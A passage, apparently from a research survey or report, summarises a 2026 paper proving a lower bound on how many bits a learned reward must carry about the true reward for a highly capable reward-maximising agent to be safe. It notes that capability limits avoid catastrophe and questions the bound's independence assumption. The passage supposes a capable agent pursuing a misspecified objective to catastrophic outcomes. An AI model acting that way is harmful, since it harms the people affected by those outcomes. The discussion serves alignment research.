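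Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine the extreme case of a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a learned reward must contain to be safe. The bound grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the agent must then know of many acceptable alternatives. Suppose the designer requires an average true reward of 0.5, and an agent with an unrelated objective would achieve at most 0.01 (counting negative rewards as zero). If even a capable agent could bring about any given outcome only once in a million attempts, the learned reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true one. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes,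 which is essentially the argument for early stopping.

The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences have far more structure, and reward models depend on it whenever they score a new reply. The more of this structure a model recovers for outcomes unlike any in its data, the less the bound applies in practice. The experiments with rare answers and invented vital signs suggest that a model can miss even simple cases until someone labels them.
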